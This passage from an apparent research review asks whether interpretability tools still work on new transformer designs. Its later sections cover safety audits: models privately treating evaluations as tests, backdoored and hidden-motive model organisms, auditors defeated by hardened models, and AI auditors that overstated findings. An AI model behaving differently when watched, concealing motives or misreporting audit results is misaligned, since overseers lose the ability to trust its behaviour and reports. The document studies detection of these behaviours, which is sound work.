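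They say the change also made states less tied to the input word, but they give no figures for this and no lens readouts from the modified models. The modified models predict text about as well as the unmodified one, so comparing their readouts would be the milder, fairer test of skip connections that the first section called for. For full removal of skip connections, the only matched comparison of readouts is still the two-number task of Lippl and colleagues.

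### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections replace the single running sum with several parallel streams, usually four, which all start as copies of the embedding. If the streams are the rows of a matrix X, each attention or MLP layer applies the rule

Xₖ = M Xₖ₋₁ + wᵀ f(r Xₖ₋₁)

The weights r combine the streams into one vector, which is the layer's input. The weights w determine how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and the small matrix M mixes the streams. The model learns all three and can adjust them for each token. In the original design by Zhu and colleagues, the model sums the streams after the last layer, then applies the usual normalization and unembedding. The natural logit lens for this design therefore decodes the sum of the streams.

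M multiplies whole streams, so it can't rotate the features within a stream, but it can still change the sum of the streams. The table uses the toy vocabulary from the first section, where the first coordinate is the score for "cat" and the second is the score for "dog".

| Mixing matrix | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Sum | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | cat |
| (0.8, 0.2; 0.2, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.8) | (2, 1) | cat |
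| (0.5, 0.5; 0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1.5) | dog |

The last matrix has columns that sum to 0.5 and 1.5, so it halves the first stream's contribution to the sum and increases the second's by half. The readout changes from "cat" to "dog" although no layer has added anything. This happens even though the matrix's rows sum to one, because the readout of the sum depends on the column sums. A column with a negative sum would reverse a stream's contribution and turn "cat" into "car", which has the opposite vector. A lens could correct for these effects by applying the remaining mixing matrices to the streams before adding them up.

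DeepSeek's version makes that correction almost unnecessary. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) require M to have no negative entries and rows and columns that sum to one. Multiplying two such matrices gives another one, so mixing preserves the sum through any number of layers. They introduced the constraint for stability. When they multiplied together the mixing matrices of many layers in a 27-billion-parameter model, the largest row or column sum reached nearly 3,000 without the constraint and about 1.6 with it.

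The second figure isn't exactly 1 because the model finds M by rescaling the columns and rows in turn and stops after 20 rounds. *oHC* (2026), a paper on a related design, also notes that a finite number of rounds doesn't satisfy the constraint exactly. Since each round ends with the rows, the remaining error is in the columns, which the readout of the sum depends on. In the worst case, the sum would include some old content about 1.6 times. That could reorder close guesses but shouldn't make the readout meaningless.

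Even when mixing preserves the sum of the streams, the sum can omit information that a layer reads. If one stream holds (2, 0) and another holds (−2, 0), their sum is zero, but a layer that reads only the first still receives "cat". Such differences tend to fade under constrained mixing. The second matrix in the table reduces the difference between the streams to 60 percent of its previous size at each layer, so less than 1 percent would remain after ten layers if no layer wrote new differences.

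Zhu and colleagues examined a trained billion-parameter model with four unconstrained streams. Its layers relied mostly on the last few outputs and on some of the very earliest. The inputs to neighboring layers were less similar than in an ordinary model. The input embedding contributed to most layers but not to the final output. An ordinary model can remove the embedding only by writing something that cancels it, whereas unconstrained mixing can give it no weight. Mixing with columns that sum to one can't do this, so the input word might stay longer in the summed readout in DeepSeek's version, though nobody seems to have tested this.

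In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied the streams of a constrained model with 781 million parameters, which they trained and released. They set two of its four streams to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the predictions this repaired. The average was between 58 and 84 percent, depending on the streams, so the streams duplicate much of each other's content. But they aren't interchangeable, since with streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82 percent of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67 percent. In the middle layers, the streams formed two groups, with similar states within each group, and the groups became less distinct toward the last layers.

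The model was weak and passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They didn't apply a lens, but the model is public, so someone could run the logit lens on the sum of the streams and on each stream separately.

Developers have good reasons to adopt the design. Xie and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model reached a loss 0.021 lower than the same model with plain addition, and using four streams added 6.7 percent to training time. In an earlier test of unconstrained hyper-connections, the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. Xie and colleagues also report using the constrained version in DeepSeek's in-house training, though they don't name a released model that has it.

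### Attention over earlier layers

Attention Residuals, a 2026 design from the team behind the Kimi models, give up the running sum. The model stores the output vᵢ of each earlier layer separately, with the embedding as v₀, and every layer reads a weighted average of them. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the rule for the input to layer l, which in slightly simplified notation is

aₗ = Σ αₗᵢ vᵢ, where αₗᵢ is proportional to exp(qₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

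The vector qₗ is learned, and the weights αₗᵢ are positive and sum to one. With this design, layer 30 can read layer 3's output separately from everything other layers have added. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that it can't do this in an ordinary model.

Each weight is a single number that multiplies a whole vector, so it doesn't rotate the vector. Averaging the outputs of different layers also works best if those outputs share coordinates. But one layer's input is no longer guaranteed to resemble the next layer's. Suppose the stored outputs are (2, 0) and (0, 2). A layer with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 receives (1.8, 0.2), which decodes to "cat". If the next layer gives the same two outputs weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they contribute (0.4, 1.6), which decodes to "dog".

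Applying the logit lens to a layer's input would therefore show what that layer has selected, which may differ from the model's current best guess. If the model also forms its final state as a weighted average, applying the weights from that final average to the outputs available so far could give a result closer to the usual lens.

In practice, the layers may be less selective than the formula allows. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the weights in deeper layers became nearly uniform, with the largest at about 0.2. But the version they criticize attends to cumulative states, which resemble one another, whereas the rule above uses each layer's separate output. When they used separate changes instead, perplexity was 1.7 to 8.2 percent lower than with standard designs.

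*Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that the full design has to keep every earlier output in memory. Another version uses less memory by keeping some plain addition. It divides the layers into groups and adds up the outputs within each group, so a layer selects from the embedding, the totals of finished groups and the current group's partial sum. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses this version and starts a new group after every four transformer blocks. Within a group, the argument for shared coordinates is the same as for an ordinary model.

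No published study appears to have applied a lens, a probe or a neuron analysis to a model with Attention Residuals. This is the most important gap, because the design is already in use at large scale. Luo and Cai report that ordinary fine-tuning can convert an existing model to their version. Researchers could therefore run the same lenses before and after conversion, and compare the results with those from a copy that received the same fine-tuning but kept plain addition.

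### Models that generate by diffusion

Diffusion language models usually keep ordinary skip connections but run the whole network many times on the same stretch of text. They start with masked or random tokens and fill in or revise them at each pass, or denoising step. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied two readouts to the intermediate states of four such models. The table gives the highest rate, across all layers and steps, at which a readout's top guess matched the final token.

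| Model | Unembedding alone | Full output head | Where guesses become readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, 124 million parameters | 8% | 87% | Gradually, over all layers |
| SEDD, 124 million | 72% | 86% | Gradually, over all layers |
| Dream, 7 billion | 93% | Not applicable | Abruptly, at layer 22 of 28 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | 100% | Not applicable | Abruptly, at layer 26 of 32 |

MDLM's 8 percent is weak evidence about its intermediate states. Its final normalization depends on how much noise is left in the text, and applying the unembedding alone skips this step even at the last layer. The logit lens normally includes the final normalization, and MDLM is readable with it. The difference between MDLM and SEDD is more interesting because they share an architecture and training data and differ only in their training loss, which changed the first readout ninefold.

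The high rates also include tokens that were already visible in the input. At positions still masked, MDLM's last layer matched the final token only 3.6 percent of the time at the first step and 53.1 percent at the last step.

LLaDA is further evidence that states can change smoothly between layers without being readable. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) found in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* that neighboring states in its first 13 layers had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so each layer turned the state by less than about 18 degrees. Yet the lens recovered final tokens only from layer 26 on. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and kept Qwen's less smooth early layers, but it also became readable late and abruptly.

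Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, looked at what passes from one denoising step to the next in DiffusionGemma, an experimental model according to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*. Besides the current tokens, the model passes on a vector for each position:

s = Σ p(w) e(w), summed over tokens w

where p(w) is the predicted probability of a token and e(w) is its embedding. Engels and colleagues used the logit lens to limit these vectors to tokens with a probability above 3 percent. The model did as well on benchmarks as before. Even in the first steps, more than 85 percent of those tokens matched or resembled a token that ended up at the same position or within ten positions of it.

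The model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read, depends heavily on whether the vectors count as readable. The upper bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if they don't, and 1.1 times if they do. The larger figure assumes 48 steps, but the model typically stops after 12 to 16.

The vectors are readable largely because Google built them as averages of token embeddings. Engels and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for models with a different design or training. They also found a case where the final text alone would mislead a reader. Asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" for any final digit 3, the model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. Their lens reads only what passes between denoising steps, so it doesn't show how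 DiffusionGemma's states change from layer to layer within a step.

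## Relying on interpretability in future systems

Developers don't yet know how well existing interpretability tools will work on models that replace plain addition with several streams or with attention over earlier layers. This now matters in practice because laboratories use evidence from inside their models in safety assessments.

### How laboratories use internal evidence

Developers mostly check a model by its answers and its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team expects these checks to get weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but it now gives more attention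 to research that could help with safety within 18 months, including monitoring internal states and finding the causes of incidents such as cyber exploits against real systems.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one tool already in use. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an intermediate state x into a text, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the text alone:

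x → explanation → x̂

Training rewards both copies when x̂ is close to x. It doesn't directly reward explanations for being true, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models.

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. One test checked whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16 percent of cases, the NLA explanations contained signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned this. The figure was 26 percent on a coding benchmark and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in real use if the model's internal states distinguish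 the two.

NLA explanations can be wrong, and sometimes they include details that don't appear in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. Both copies in an NLA start out as the model under study, so a new model needs a new NLA.

### Will the next design still be legible?

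One view is that legibility is a by-product of choices made for performance, so it could disappear when those choices change. nostalgebraist explains the logit lens this way. Cammarata also calls the readable neurons of improved image models an unintended effect of changes meant to help deep layers learn, but does not conclude that legibility could disappear. Designers who never aimed at legibility have little reason to notice its loss. Llama 3's early layers are already much harder to read than Llama 2's.

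testingthewaters points out that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's neuron methods apply to laboratories' unpublished architectures. The post expects at least some of the work to transfer, perhaps until fully recurrent designs become the norm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

The opposite view is that networks trained on the same kind of data have to keep track of many of the same things, so similar legible structure should appear in different designs. Cammarata comes closest to this view, along with Tigges and colleagues. Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts language models, including models with trillions of parameters such as Kimi K3. There is also older evidence from recurrent networks, which aren't transformers and process text one step at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*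 recounts how researchers in 2015 and 2016 found neurons in these networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

In Ouro, lenses fitted to each loop recovered content that the usual J-lens missed, so a failed readout can result from using the wrong tool.

This evidence is less varied than it looks, because nearly all the language models in question have skip connections, and many recurrent networks also carry a memory forward partly by addition. The counts by inneratom-ai also showed that readable neurons don't guarantee small circuits. The two views partly concern different things. The by-product view is most plausible for the plain logit lens, which requires states to be in the unembedding's coordinates. The case for deeper causes rests mostly on describable neurons and on content that fitted tools can recover.

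A developer could also deliberately choose designs that keep models legible, even if those designs have drawbacks. Regulators or customers could require such designs. Research on interpretability by design comes closest to this position, but it mostly develops designs that developers could choose. One option is sparse weights, but they take too much computation for a frontier model.

Other options, such as DiffusionGemma's readable vectors and the sparse attention of Draye and colleagues, hardly reduce performance. The best argument for choosing a legible design before training is that a developer may otherwise discover, after an expensive training run, that the old interpretability tools no longer work, and will then be under strong pressure to release the model anyway.

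Any interpretability requirement has to specify a measurement, and a design can score well on that measurement while the computation moves to where the measurement doesn't detect it, as may have happened with SoLU. More generally, training a model to do well on a readout can weaken the readout as evidence, because a good result may then reflect the training instead of the property the readout was supposed to detect.

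### Finding planted behaviors

To test whether a tool can uncover something hidden in a model, researchers need to already know what is hidden. They therefore train model organisms, which are models deliberately given an unusual or unwanted behavior, and ask an auditor to find that behavior.

Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had to name the motive. With NLAs and no access to the training data that had planted the motive, it succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent without NLAs, even with other interpretability tools.

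That's a large improvement, but a clean report from such an auditor would mean very little. Suppose half of all candidate models had a hidden motive, and the auditor found it 15 percent of the time and never raised a false alarm. After a clean report, the probability of a hidden motive would be

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The audit would have lowered it only from 50 to 46 percent. An auditor that found 90 percent of such motives would lower it to 9 percent.

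Shone and Dunlap tried individual neurons as auditing tools. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and chose and interpreted neurons using the passages that activate them, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. Some of their test models had backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only after a certain trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly more widely, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In these models, neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. Fine-tuning had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, which may be why descriptions of neurons were useful.

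Neurons were also fairly good at recognizing harmful text, generally better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test of only the model's answers could easily miss this.

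Auditors do worse when someone has made a model's behavior harder to find. Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviors, in March 2026. According to *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), developers increasingly rely on automated auditors before release, but AuditBench showed that these auditors largely fail on models hardened against them.

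### The Model Organism Lottery

A tool's score on these tests also depends on how the researchers planted the behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviors in many different ways. One group of models believed eight false facts about baking cakes, another preferred Italian dishes whenever food came up, and a third mentioned submarines in any military context. The models started from OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, or from Gemma 3 1B.

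The researchers used three kinds of training:

- Fine-tuning on transcripts in which a model shows the behavior.
- Fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey it indirectly.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt.

They applied each kind twice, once with only the behavior's data and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, for a total of six methods. All six add a training step to a finished model. A seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with some of the data changed to fit the behavior. This is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted habit during ordinary training.

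Counting repeats, there were 61 models. Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 by distillation. For each, they trained a clean model on the answers of a model that had the other architecture and already showed the behavior.

A behavior that appears more often may be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models in the same group showed it about equally often when triggered. Nearly all came within 6 percentage points of the integrated model. Without a trigger, the behavior appeared in 0.14 percent of responses on average. The researchers also gave ordinary outputs to an AI investigator that hadn't been told what to look for, and it found almost nothing. The exceptions were OLMo models trained on documents about submarines, so the researchers left that combination of behavior and method out of the main results.

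They then tried four tools. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's states. The other three start from the average difference between the states of the altered model and those of the original:

Δ = average of (x_altered − x_original)

In activation steering, the researchers added Δ to the states while the model answered unrelated prompts, and an AI investigator tried to guess the behavior from the results. They also decoded Δ with the logit lens and the J-lens, and added up the probability of relevant words among the top 100.

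The toy vocabulary shows why subtraction helps. If the original model has the state (0, 3) and the altered one has (0.5, 3), both read as "dog". Their difference, (0.5, 0), reads as "cat", so subtracting reveals a change that neither readout shows by itself.

The table gives the average accuracy of activation oracles.

| How the model acquired the behavior | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
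| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. The other results were hard to predict. The ranking of training methods changed from one behavior to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. For the Italian food models, the logit lens didn't follow the pattern for integrated DPO. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The submarine behavior was generally harder to find when the researchers planted it with synthetic data instead of data from outside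 sources.

Chance in training doesn't seem to explain these differences. Shuffling the order of the training data hardly changed the scores, but the researchers tested this only on the cake models, which were hard to read.

The OLMo models within each group all had the same architecture. So if a tool finds a planted behavior in the old design but misses it in the new one, the reason may be how someone planted the behavior rather than the architecture. The study is limited because the models are small, the behaviors are harmless, and matching how often a behavior appears doesn't make the models alike in every other way.

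### Why easy test models mislead

Fine-tuning a model only on text about cakes may shift its internal states toward the representation of cakes on every prompt, including prompts about tax law. A tool can then identify the subject of the fine-tuning without detecting anything about the behavior the model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such traces in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and attributed them to a form of overfitting. Mixing ordinary training data into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, a more consistent effect than Szablewski and colleagues found.

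A behavior that develops over a long and varied training run may leave no such trace. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) likewise warns that hidden behaviors may be easier to expose in its test models than in hardened models or models whose behaviors emerge naturally.

Researchers can also compare a test model with the original it was made from, and the tools in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally worked better with that comparison. A new design trained from scratch has no original. Its developer can compare the finished model with an earlier checkpoint, but this finds only what changed after the checkpoint, so it would miss a behavior that both versions share.

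### Checks for a new model

A developer who wants to rely on internal evidence from a new design can start by refitting the interpretability tools. For a looped model, this means fitting a separate lens for the end of each loop. For a model with several streams, it means decoding their sum as well as each stream. Controls such as shuffled labels show how much a fitted tool appears to find when there is nothing to find. If the refitted tool passes, it can recover the content from the model's states, at least on similar text. The model may still not use that content, and the tool may have worked out the answer itself, as the tuned lens did with "red". A failure is also hard to interpret until someone has tried other tools.

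Next, the developer should change what the tool reads and see whether the model's behavior changes as predicted. The test has to include random changes of the same size for comparison, as a recent failure shows. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same six questions Anthropic had used and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with it. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a test should include written answers as well.

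A successful intervention shows that the content affects behavior on the prompts tested, but the model may still have other ways to produce the same result. For example, Ouro's later loops could restore a concept that researchers had deleted from an earlier one.

The developer can also plant known behaviors in models and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told about them can find them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several planting methods, including distillation from models trained with DPO, and matching how often the behavior appears. The test should also include models with nothing planted, to measure false alarms. When Rosu and Wang first trained AI auditors to find problems, the auditors learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Including models without planted behaviors was necessary to keep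 false alarms rare.

Even a perfect score leaves room for misses. If an auditor finds all of n independently planted behaviors, the highest miss rate p still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 behaviors, p is about 14 percent. This limit applies only to behaviors like the planted ones, and the developer is most worried about behaviors that arise in some other way.

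Finally, the developer can train small models of the old and new designs on the same data, to about the same loss, and run the refitted tools, interventions and planted-behavior tests on both. Of these checks, only this one can separate the effect of the new design from the effect of the tools or the training. It requires several training runs per design and the same planting methods in each. If the new design does as well as the old one, the change probably hasn't reduced legibility at that size, by those measures. The result may not carry over to a much larger model. And if the tools missed most planted behaviors in the old design, doing equally well on the new one is no reason to trust them there.
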